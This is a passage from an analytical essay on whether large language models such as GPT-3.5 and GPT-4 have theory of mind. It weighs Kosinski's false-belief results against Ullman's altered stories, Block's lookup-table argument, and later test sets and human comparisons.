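Kosinski equates GPT-4's score with that of six-year-old children, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the comparison, but it is a loose one. In February 2023 he matched a score of 70% to seven-year-olds, and in March he matched the same score to six-year-olds, after switching to the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues for his figures on children. The children in that meta-analysis mostly chose between two answers, and they did not have to get 16 answers right to earn a point.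 As Kosinski points out, they also had dolls and pictures to help them.

Davinci-003's score fell in two steps. In the March 2023 version of the paper, it solved 90% of the tasks. After Kosinski corrected the tasks on reviewers' advice, its score on the false-belief stories and their reversed versions fell to 60%. Adding the controls then lowered it to 20%. Kosinski at one point attributes the whole drop from 90% to 20% to the controls, but by his own figures, 30 of the 70 points were lost before he added them.

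GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%, and Kosinski takes this as a sign that its answers are robust. But the 95% comes from the March 2023 release and the uncorrected tasks, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. The whole drop came from the transfer tasks, where GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 60%. Its score on the contents tasks stayed at 90%.

A sceptic can argue that the original announcement was wrong. Kosinski had credited davinci-003 with the abilities of a nine-year-old, but the model lost most of its score on a better test. It seemed to follow John's belief in the cat story, yet that result was a poor guide to its performance across 40 tasks. Another round of corrections and controls might lower GPT-4's score in the same way.

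Kosinski can answer that the controls separated a model that often relied on the usual plot from a newer, more capable one that mostly did not. This difference also somewhat weakens the contrast that *Understanding Large Language Models* draws between his result and the psychologist Tomer Ullman's altered tasks, because Ullman's failures came from davinci-003, which also fails most of Kosinski's tasks. Kosinski replied to Ullman that a handful of variations on two tasks is anecdotal. Still, the 75% comes from variations on only two plots.

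Kosinski also argues that the models are detecting false beliefs rather than using a separate trick for each type of task, because scores on the contents and transfer tasks had a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models ranged from ones that could barely follow a story to GPT-4, and almost any two reading tests would correlate strongly over such a range. GPT-4 scored 90% on one type of task and 60% on the other, which suggests that the two don't require exactly the same ability.

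### Either the models have it or the tests do not measure it

In the 2023 versions, Kosinski argues that the models either attribute mental states or pass the tests by exploiting patterns in language. He calls the second possibility quite extraordinary, because nobody, including the psychologists who designed the tests, had noticed such patterns. If a machine can pass without theory of mind, he asks, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?" Decades of research on children would then rest on tests that don't require theory of mind.

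The dilemma depends on a test measuring the same thing in everyone who takes it. Kosinski himself gives a reason to doubt this when discussing how to interpret failures. Underprivileged children once did badly on an intelligence-test item because they did not know what a regatta was, so the item measured reasoning in some children and vocabulary in others. A false-belief story may likewise measure an understanding of belief in a four-year-old and familiarity with the plot in a language model, in which case psychologists could keep using it with four-year-olds.

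In Kosinski's own results, davinci-003 solved 60% of the 40 tasks without controls but only 20% with them. So on 16 tasks it got the false-belief stories right in both directions but failed at least one control. Some of those failures may have had other causes. Kosinski suggests that a model that gets a story about a transparent container wrong may not understand transparency. But if even some of the failures came from following the usual plot, then a model can pass false-belief stories without tracking beliefs, and this needs no extraordinary explanation.

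The second option is also less shocking to psychologists than Kosinski implies. Bloom and German argued in 2000 that the false-belief task is a poor measure of what children know about minds, and the three-box experiment suggests that some four-year-olds pass it by using a simpler rule.

The dilemma reduces to a demand for consistency. Anyone who accepts a set of answers as evidence of theory of mind in a child but rejects the same answers from a machine needs to explain why. Two such reasons are that the machine has been exposed to the test and that it fails controls. In the later version, Kosinski no longer insists on two options and considers three explanations: the models might recall the endings of similar stories, succeed by chance or superficial patterns, or track what the characters believe. He grants that the first two probably explain some of the answers and argues only that the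 third may explain others.

### A brain made of Chinese Rooms

Someone might accept that GPT-4's answers follow the characters' beliefs and still deny that a computer program can attribute anything to anyone. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument for this denial in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions. People outside think the replies come from a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand language either.

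Kosinski agrees that there is no real understanding in Searle's room. He thinks, however, that the room resembles a single neuron, which takes in signals and passes on others according to fixed rules, and that a large network can have properties that none of its neurons has. His argument runs as follows:

1. The brain of a Chinese speaker understands Chinese, although no single neuron in it does.
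2. Replace every neuron with a tiny room, whose operator follows instructions and does exactly what the neuron did. This replica still understands Chinese and still has theory of mind, although no operator has any idea what the whole is doing.
3. Now start again with one such room. Add millions more, connect them in layers as in a language model, and train the network to predict the next word in Chinese texts. At some point it will be able to solve false-belief tasks.
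4. Go on adding and rearranging rooms until the network is the replica from step 2.
5. A single room has no theory of mind and the replica does, so theory of mind must appear somewhere in between.

Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether it appears before, together with or after the ability to solve false-belief tasks.

The argument depends heavily on its second step. Kosinski cites the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec in support of it, but a follower of Searle can reply that the replica only behaves like a Chinese speaker, and whether it does more than that is the point in dispute. Kosinski also likens his reasoning to the philosopher Ned Block's case of the Chinese nation, in which a population plays the part of a brain's neurons, though Block devised that case to cast doubt on the idea that the right organisation is enough for a mind.

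If we grant the second step, the argument defeats the common objection that a language model can't have theory of mind just because each of its parts follows simple rules. Kosinski made the same point to Gilson: if a human brain can do it, "why shouldn't a silicon brain do it?"

But we can't tell from the argument where on the path today's models are, and the path is less smooth than it sounds. Kosinski notes that ageing brains keep many of their abilities after losing a good deal of tissue, so it would be odd for the replica to lose its mind as soon as we removed a few neurons. That is plausible for a damaged brain, but a language model has a different structure and a different history of learning, and "rearranging" it into a brain would mean rebuilding most of it. We can therefore infer little about networks that learned from text from what happens when brains lose neurons.

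In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models cannot have a theory of mind, however large they grow, because theory of mind is a causal theory and language models cannot learn causal relations. The first premise is reasonable, since predicting where John will look requires knowing that what he saw affects what he believes and that what he believes affects what he does. The second is a sweeping claim, and davinci-003's predictions about John depended on whether he was in the room when the cat moved. That could reflect a pattern in stories rather than a grasp of causes, but it is the kind of dependence that a causal theory of belief predicts.

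Kosinski concedes that it would be preposterous to credit a single room with theory of mind "even if it could tackle ToM tasks". So he too thinks that the right answers are not enough, and that the kind of system producing them also matters. If so, a score of 75%, or even 100%, can't by itself establish that GPT-4 has theory of mind.

There is also some evidence that a model can pass theory-of-mind tests before it has a coherent theory of mind. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, predicted people's actions from their mental states, its answers were inconsistent with those it gave when inferring mental states from actions. If both sets of answers came from one theory, they should be consistent.

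Kosinski adds that the distinction hardly matters for practical purposes. He cites Alan Turing's remark that people politely assume that others think. He also points out that a machine that can track beliefs will be better at advising people, and at deceiving them, whatever we say about its mind. He is right about the practical effects, but the choice between a second-order description and a first-order one still matters, because they can lead to different predictions about how a model will answer questions about a new story.

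### The letter from Pang and colleagues

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that Kosinski infers too much from his results, though they do not deny that a language model could have theory of mind. Like Dennett, they start from Morgan's canon, but they acknowledge that the canon may lack justification and that researchers can make the opposite mistake of overlooking association. They write that Kosinski's controls exclude simple rules of thumb but not associative learning, in which a system learns which things go together.

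Pang and colleagues suggest that a model might pass without theory of mind. Because the newer models improved so suddenly, they think it likely that developers had trained or engineered them to solve such tasks. Kosinski had argued the opposite in 2023, because there was no sign of deliberate engineering and nobody was known to have a method for it. Neither argument is strong. A sudden improvement can come from greater general ability, and a lack of signs means little when a company does not disclose how it trained its model.

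The other possibility is that patterns in the training text are enough for a model to pass the tests. People with theory of mind wrote that text and rated the models' answers during later training, so a model could reproduce the logic of their reasoning by recognising patterns. Kosinski partly answers this in his paper. He regards earlier exposure to similar stories as inevitable and as "central to our argument", since he hypothesises that models learn about minds from such stories, much as children partly do. He adds that a model which had memorised solutions would still have to adapt them to the controls and the reversed stories.

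The two sides are closer than they appear, because "pattern recognition" can refer to two different things. A model may have learned only that owners return to the first location, which is not a theory of mind. Or it may have learned that people expect what they have seen or been told, and act on it, which is a large part of learning about belief.

Pang and colleagues propose ways to distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that has been drilled on false-belief tasks. A drilled model should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for example when the story has the usual structure but says that the container is transparent. Kosinski's true-belief controls test for much the same error. GPT-4 avoided it in at least 90% of the contents tasks, but its lower score on the transfer tasks is weaker evidence against drilling. Developers could also have trained a model on the controls,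 so passing them would not completely rule out drilling.

The letter's more demanding proposal is to use tasks with radically different patterns from those in the published literature, not just new characters and objects. Kosinski's 40 tasks do not meet that standard because, although their details are new, they all involve a mislabelled container or an object that someone moves. Pang and colleagues want several kinds of evidence to support the same conclusion before anyone attributes theory of mind to a model, as researchers who study animals and children have come to expect.

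Kosinski appears not to have published a reply, but he could cite other supporting work. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) lists studies in which GPT-4 also did well on indirect requests, misdirection, and inferences linking what people perceive, believe and do. These tasks go beyond containers and moved objects, so GPT-4's success is harder to explain as memorisation of two plots. However, psychologists designed most of these tests for humans, and a model can do well on many of them even though a small change to any one could easily make it fail.

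## The case against: Ullman's altered tasks

Within weeks of Kosinski's first preprint, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes of this kind to two of its stories, the popcorn story and the cat story, so that the usual answer was no longer right. He found that GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving that answer (Ullman, 2023, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*). GPT-3.5 is his name for davinci-003, the model that had done best in Kosinski's preprint. OpenAI has long since replaced it, so the probabilities below don't describe current models, but Ullman's arguments from them apply to newer models too.

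### Eight changes to two stories

Ullman kept Kosinski's procedure and gave the model two unfinished sentences for each story. One is about what the character believes ("She believes that the bag is full of …"). The other is about what the character will do or enjoys, which depends on that belief. The table gives the probability the model gave to the wrong word in each sentence.

| Change to the story | Wrong word | What the character thinks | What the character will do or enjoys |
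|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
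| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Three of the changes affect what the character can see. Sam's bag is now "made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside", and she finds it and reads the label. A reader would expect her to notice the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In the cat story, a glass chest and a clear plastic box replace the basket and the box. John can see the cat when he comes home, but the model still answered that he thinks it is in the chest. The error persisted when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and when he made the containers opaque again but had the cat's tail stick out of the box. In the third change, the cat sits on top of the basket and then on top of the box. Ullman grants that the model's error here may come from a poor grasp of "in"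 and "on" rather than of belief.

Two changes make the label useless to Sam. In one story, she cannot read, so she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn. In the other, she fills the bag with popcorn, writes the "chocolate" label herself and then reads it. Ullman wrote this second version as an extreme case after noticing in several trials that the label strongly affected the model's answer when the character read it at the end of the story.

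In two more of the altered tasks, the character learns the truth in advance. In one, a friend tells Sam that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and the story says that Sam believes her friend. In the other, Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes when John asked Mark to move the cat.

The last change is the simplest and requires no grasp of transparency or of other people's testimony. While John is away, Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box, and then leaves too. Both men return, and the model is asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet the model gave a 99% probability that he thinks it is in the basket. It gave the same answer for John, as Ullman reasoned it would if it had merely learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

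One of the sixteen answers did not flip. For the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%) more often than with "chocolate" (36%). Ullman reported a wrong answer here in an earlier version of the paper, then corrected it after tracing the difference to an accidental double space before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. With the extra space, "chocolate" rises to 53%, against 39% for "popcorn". The correction labels both figures "chocolate", but the second must be for "popcorn".

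A stray keystroke can reverse the model's answer, which supports Ullman's view that the model is fragile. This sensitivity also makes a single probability near 50%, such as the 54% for where Mark will look, weak evidence for either side. The wrong answers that the model gave a probability above 90% are stronger evidence.

The wording of the cat stories is not entirely fair. All four keep a sentence from Kosinski's original, that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", and in the last version Ullman extends it to Mark. The sentence suggests a false belief, which is hard to reconcile with a phone call in which John hears what is about to happen. A hurried human reader might be misled by it too. But the model did just as badly on the popcorn stories, which contain no such sentence.

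### One failure against a hundred successes

Ullman argues that a few odd failures can count against GPT-3.5 even if it solved most of Kosinski's original tasks and its average hardly drops. In his analogy, a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It scores over 99%, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply.

The machine might have memorised the times tables, or it might have learned a procedure. Both would give 25 for 5 × 5, so further questions of that sort cannot distinguish them. The procedure also works for larger numbers:

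213 × 261 = (213 × 200) + (213 × 60) + (213 × 1) = 42,600 + 12,780 + 213 = 55,593

A memorised multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for a larger product, so a larger product tests whether someone can multiply. In the same way, the altered stories can distinguish a model that tracks Sam's belief from one that follows the usual plot, but the usual popcorn story cannot. The psychologist Alison Gopnik makes a similar comparison in *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* (Whang, 2023). She says she has read enough about general relativity to know the words, but could not use the theory to predict anything new.

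The rule for updating odds makes the argument more exact:

odds after a result = odds before it × P(result if the model tracks beliefs) / P(result if it follows the usual plot)

Both kinds of model nearly always get the standard story right, so the fraction is close to 1 and even a hundred successes barely change the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that tracks beliefs would fail one altered story in ten and a model that follows the plot would fail nine in ten. A single failure then divides the odds that the model tracks beliefs by nine. But this effect depends on how often a model that tracks beliefs would fail for some other reason.

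In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski objects that Ullman selected two tasks out of forty and offered anecdotes instead of statistics. We cannot infer from a few tasks that a model fails how many others it can solve.

Ullman says that he does not describe every case he tried, so readers cannot tell how many alterations GPT-3.5 handled correctly. It handled at least one in Kosinski's own experiment, where it correctly followed John's belief when John watched Mark move the cat. The eight stories therefore don't show that the model always follows the usual plot. But Ullman wanted to test whether the successes came from a general ability, not to estimate a failure rate, and a well-chosen failure counts for more in such a test than a representative one.

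Kosinski credits Ullman and other critics with helping him improve his methods, and he added his true-belief controls after Ullman's paper appeared. Davinci-003's score fell to 20% on the full set, which largely supports Ullman's conclusion about that model.

One of the new controls closely resembles Ullman's story about the friend, except that a cousin phones Sam after she has read the label, whereas Ullman's friend speaks before she reads it. GPT-4 answered Kosinski's version correctly 99.6% of the time. It did less well when Sam looked inside the bag first and then read the misleading label, answering "popcorn" 88.5% of the time. This is only one story, but it suggests that a label read last still swayed GPT-4 slightly, an effect Ullman had found in its predecessor.

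Kosinski's other reply is that a model may fail the stories about transparent containers because it does not understand transparency. If so, a model that tracks beliefs could still fail them, and failure would be weaker evidence against belief tracking. This would explain at most the errors about the transparent bag and the transparent cat containers. It would not explain those about the friend's advice, the protruding tail or Mark.

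Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the explanation. They gave fourteen stories about transparent containers to GPT-4 and a later version of GPT-3.5, twenty times each, and added short phrases that supplied one missing inference at a time. Without these phrases, both models were correct about 20% of the time, close to the result of an earlier, larger test built on Ullman's variations.

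| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| The character looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Spelling out what "transparent" means did not help, so Kosinski's particular explanation is probably wrong. GPT-4 seems to have missed the step from looking at something to recognising it. Its score was low for recognising the label, so the extra sentence was not enough by itself, and middling for visualising, so a mental verb was not enough either. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful addition.

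Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns but lacked a robust theory of mind. The inference it missed is arguably part of theory of mind, since knowing what people believe requires knowing what they learn by looking. Telling the model that Sam recognises the popcorn also supplies much of that inference. But Pi and colleagues mention a study in which people also did relatively badly on the transparent version. If people who have theory of mind often get a story wrong, a model's failure on it counts much less against the model than a failure on 213 × 261 would. The question about Mark fits Ullman's analogy better.

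### The presumption against theory of mind

Ullman also argues that when someone claims a language model has spontaneously developed theory of mind, we should "start by presuming strongly" that it has not, rather than treat the two possibilities as equally likely.

His reason is a known human bias. People see faces in clouds and attribute mental states to the wind and germs. Ullman reminded Whang of a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Nearly all viewers described the shapes as people, and one viewer called a triangle "the villain". Discover's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives an example closer to chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA imitated a therapist mostly by repeating the patient's words, yet it convinced many people that it understood them.

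This bias is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation. It is a weaker reason to distrust a controlled experiment, because an observer's tendency to see intentions in triangles cannot change the probability a model assigns to "basket". It can still affect what the observer concludes from that probability.

Ullman's presumption resembles Pang and colleagues' use of Morgan's canon, but it is stricter, because it counts against a claim of theory of mind even before anyone has found a simpler explanation that works.

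Kosinski's remaining reply, in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, concerns this presumption. He writes that no study can prove that language models lack theory of mind. Its absence is the null hypothesis, which researchers assume until they have enough evidence to reject it, and failing to reject it does not prove it.

That is correct, but it does little to weaken Ullman's argument. If absence is the null hypothesis, Kosinski and Ullman start from the same assumption. Ullman asks whether theory of mind has emerged in these models and answers only "Probably not". Failures can support that answer without proving it, just as a long search of the most likely ponds that finds no black swans makes it less likely that there are any in the area. Kosinski's point counts only against the claim that the eight failures settle the question permanently, or for all language models.

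A more serious worry is that perhaps no test result could overcome the presumption. Ullman chose not to publish a generator of altered stories or a systematic benchmark, because developers could then train a model on a vast number of examples. The model might learn to handle the whole range of possible stories without reasoning about anyone's mind. He apologises in a footnote for making future research harder by publishing these eight. But if publishing a test ruins it, and success on a private test still has to overcome a strong presumption, it would be very hard to show from a model's answers that it has theory of mind, even if it does.

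Ullman believes that silicon can in principle replicate any human mental ability, including theory of mind, and he recommends combining language models with existing formal models of how people infer each other's goals and beliefs. Presumably he would be more willing to credit such a system with theory of mind, because its builders would know that it represents beliefs. His presumption therefore depends partly on what we know about how a system works. He still found the evidence mixed in 2025, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, written with Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa.

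### Why a perfect score might not be enough

Ullman expected later models to pass his variations. He compares testing one model after another to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth must fill a leaking basin. He therefore asks what we should say about a model that passes everything. Kosinski had offered two options: either such a model has theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it, even in people.

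Ullman rejects the choice, arguing that we can go on using the tests with children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because we judge minds by both behaviour and the process behind it. It would be rude to ignore a person who told us to have a nice day, but not a recording set off by a sensor. Children also learn from far less language than models do, and we have reason to think the two are built differently.

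For the claim that process matters, Ullman cites the philosopher Ned Block. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that has this capacity and no intelligence:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one side's replies always make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
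2. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. They continue in this way until the hour is over.

The machine would answer everything sensibly, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because someone else thought of every joke and argument in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so the man's brilliant moves are no evidence of his own brilliance.

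The machine would also pass every false-belief test that fits into an hour. Its list would include the story about Mark and the cat, and any new variation a psychologist might invent. Yet it only matches strings of letters, without ever working out what anybody believes. If Block is right, no set of answers, however varied, guarantees theory of mind.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block himself supposes that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them:

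(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good argument against a definition, but it limits what the example can tell us about real systems. Davinci-003 had roughly 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so it could not have stored more than a tiny fraction of such a list. If a system of that size answered a very wide range of new stories correctly, it would have to be using a method that needs less storage than looking up answers.

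Dennett made a similar objection in his response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, Dennett held that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this condition gives up the original position because it is about what happens inside the system. He adds that if a system need only postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid that growth altogether, human brains might not.

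Block seems right that accepting the proviso means accepting his principle, but this is a very small concession, and Dennett's position remains attractive for actual machines. As long as enormous lookup tables are infeasible, wide and reliable success is strong evidence that something better than a lookup table produced it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* goes further in defending the behavioural view, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

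Block's argument also does not require a mind to work as ours does. If we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as we do, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because their brains process information differently. He excludes only processes that are too simple, and he admits that he cannot say exactly how much "richness" intelligence requires.

Ullman's case has a gap, because Block shows only that a system could pass every test by the wrong kind of process, not that language models do. A model that could interpolate across the full range of false-belief stories would fall somewhere between Block's machine and a child with a theory of belief, and Ullman gives no rule for deciding which it is closer to.

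Kosinski's three replies don't address this argument, because they all concern how to interpret failures and the argument is about success. His concession about the single Chinese Room means that he agrees with Block. He disagrees with Ullman only about whether a language model's process is the right kind.

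## Whether success survives altered tasks

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, and they mostly do. By January 2026, reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, correctly answered most new stories based on five of his changes. Almost every model still failed stories with two other changes, but people tend to get those wrong too. True-belief controls, in which the character's belief is correct, provide better evidence that some models answer according to the usual plot. One early reasoning model did worse on these controls the longer it reasoned.

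### From eight stories to a test set

Ullman published eight stories and one model's answers to them. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned his changes into a test set. They started from Kosinski's 2023 stories, wrote up to four altered versions of each, and added controls in which the label on the container is correct. Fifteen models then answered the 183 questions.

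The March 2023 release of GPT-4 got 75% of them right, slightly fewer than davinci-003 with 79%. Pi and colleagues, who later repeated part of the test, report that GPT-4 and the chat version of GPT-3.5 both scored 18.8% on contents tasks with a transparent container, far below these averages. The stories offer two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The much lower score means the models consistently gave the answer to the ordinary story, much as the youngest children consistently name the place where Sally's marble really is.

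Shapira and colleagues also adapted 30 stories from an older test called ToMi, leaving out some information and repeating some. Davinci-003 and GPT-4 had both scored 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories, but on the adapted stories davinci-003 scored 21% and GPT-4 52%, excluding questions about what one character thinks another believes. We would expect this gap from Ullman's multiplication example if davinci-003 depended more on the familiar plot.

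Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models have some theory-of-mind abilities but also use similar shortcuts. Asking the models to reason step by step did not fix this in 2023. It raised GPT-4's score on ToMi from 70% to 73% but lowered its score on a test about everyday social situations from 79% to 72%.

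### How people do on the same stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a range of tests. Both the people and the models were close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, even when the stories were new.

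The new stories kept the old plot, however, and a reviewer objected with a counterexample, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024). Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only *thinks* about taking the tickets out. She moves them to the front pocket after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that developmental psychologists, who have seen "a million" Sally-Anne tasks, might also slip up if they were skimming.

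In response, Strachan and colleagues altered three transfer stories in four of the ways Ullman had. They gave each version to each model 15 times and to about 50 people. Each of the 757 people read only one story. In the ordinary version of one story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in the cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. The test question is where Lucy will look for the juice.

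The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that both GPT models failed when the containers were transparent, when the juice stood *on* them instead of in them, and when Mia had phoned Lucy to tell her about the move. People also failed the first two versions. They tended to answer that Lucy would look where she had left the juice, although she could see it as soon as she came in. They did better with the phone call, and with the version that asks where Mia, who moved the juice, will look.

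Strachan and colleagues point out that in the two versions people failed, Lucy can find out the truth only after she returns, whereas the phone call changes her belief before then. The wording probably adds to the difficulty. Readers learn that Lucy doesn't know what happened in the kitchen, then have to answer where she will look for the juice, though the carton is in plain view and she wouldn't need to look for it. They could reasonably take this as a question about where she expects the juice to be as she opens the door.

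These results greatly weaken the evidence from Ullman's tasks with the transparent cat containers and the cat on top of the basket. GPT-4's failure on the phone call task is stronger evidence, because people handled that task.

Strachan and colleagues used only stories about a moved object, although Pi and colleagues cite the human failures as if they came from contents tasks. We therefore can't tell how often people would fail the task with the transparent bag of popcorn, so we can't use the data to excuse GPT-4's 18.8%.

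### Stories chosen to defeat a model

Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, used five of Ullman's kinds of change and added five more. In one story, Charlie buys an opaque box of green mangoes. The mangoes will ripen and turn red in a few days, but Charlie doesn't know this. A model has to apply Charlie's mistaken idea of mangoes, instead of the facts in the story, to say what colour he expects later. The four open models they tested, all from 2023, did worst on this kind of story and got between 39% and 54% of the answers right.

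Across all 68 stories, the four models answered 58% to 74% of the questions correctly. Under Kosinski's rule, which counts a story as solved only if all 16 answers are correct, the best model solved 4.4% of the stories and the worst solved none. But three of the four also solved none of the seven unaltered stories. We can't learn from such models whether success survives alteration, because they had so little success to begin with. Nickel and colleagues suspected that more advanced models would be able to solve the altered stories.

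Ullman had chosen not to publish a generator of altered stories. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built one, called ExploreToM, which searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong:

1. The program has a list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple or telling someone something in private. For each action it has rules about what changes and who finds out. Someone may be watching in secret, or may be distracted by a phone and miss what happens.
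2. It puts a few actions together and generates questions about them, for instance whether Anne knows that the apple is salted. The correct answers follow from the rules, without help from a language model.
3. The model under test answers the questions, and the program rates the unfinished story. A low rating is good.
4. The program extends the stories with the lowest ratings by a few more actions and repeats the process.

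The rating has two parts:

rating = the model's accuracy on the story + a penalty if the story is unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements

GPT-4o's worst result was 9%, in a setting where characters move objects between containers and between rooms. This score covers only questions about one character's mental state, not questions about what one character thinks another believes. In the easiest of the 18 settings, which involved private conversations, GPT-4o scored 77%. The lowest score for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was zero.

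The often-quoted 9% does not estimate how often GPT-4o misjudges what someone believes, because the search keeps the stories that GPT-4o gets wrong and drops the ones it gets right. The figure also comes from the worst of 18 settings. A similar search would find stories that a careful human reader gets wrong. The result does show that failures were easy to find in late 2024, even with questions about one person's beliefs.

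Some of those failures may have little to do with reasoning about minds. Sclar and colleagues found that the models had trouble keeping track of where things were, and a model that can't track an object can't work out who knows where it is. The secret watchers changed GPT-4o's scores by only a few points in most settings, though one might expect them to be the hard part.

Results from the generator also support Ullman's concern about training. When Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ExploreToM stories, its score on ToMi rose by 27 points, so a later model's success on stories of this type could come from practice on them. But training helped only if the stories required tracking someone's beliefs, not just objects, and Sclar and colleagues think ordinary text seldom requires this. If they are right, Kosinski's idea that models learn about minds as a by-product of predicting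 text is less plausible, at least when the text hasn't been selected for stories that require tracking beliefs.

### Which step fails

A failing score doesn't show what went wrong. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, what they manage on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track partway through a long sentence has made a performance error.

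Psychologists have had the same dispute about why three-year-olds fail the false-belief task. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes two positions. Empiricists think children acquire the concept of belief at about four, when they begin to pass. Nativists think younger children already have the concept but fail because the task demands too much of their attention and self-control.

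Bloom and German pointed out that children need more than an understanding of false belief to pass the test. This applies even more to altered tasks, which add demands such as knowing that people can see through glass or telling "in" from "on".

Pi and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these demands. They borrowed a method from the study of how people read, in which two texts differ in a single feature, so that any difference in the response must come from that feature. In one of their fourteen stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating. To get from the story to "ice cream", a reader has to make four inferences:

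- Because the container is transparent, Anna can see what is inside.
- Because she reads the label, she is looking at the container.
- Because she is looking at it, she recognises the ice cream.
- Because she recognises the ice cream, she believes that she has found ice cream, and so that must be what delights her.

Pi and colleagues wrote these inferences into the story one at a time. The score of GPT-4 (June 2023 release) rose from about 20% to about 90%, and most of the rise came when they added that Anna recognised what was inside. The model could therefore usually make the last inference, from what Anna recognises to what she believes and wants, which is the one a false-belief task is meant to test.

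Other explanations of the jump are less convincing. Mentioning the label last made little difference, since the score was 36% when Anna looked before she read the label and 40% when she looked afterwards. The improvement appeared in 13 of the 14 stories, so it was probably not an accident of wording like Ullman's double space. Pi and colleagues add that their helpful versions were no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the unhelpful ones, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was just matching the text to stories in its training data.

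The experiment supports a narrow claim about performance rather than competence: in mid-2023, GPT-4 could infer a belief from what a character recognised, but its low score on the transparent-container task hid this ability. The experiment does not show that GPT-4 had a sound theory of mind, because anyone who fails to see that looking at something lets a person recognise it will often misjudge beliefs.

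If we may put every wrong answer down to some missing piece of common sense, however, no result could count against a model. It helps to require that the researcher remove the extra demand without giving away part of the answer. Adding "She recognises what is inside" does not quite meet this requirement, because it tells the model something about Anna's mind. Giving the model time to reason meets it much better, because it adds nothing to the story.

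### Reasoning models

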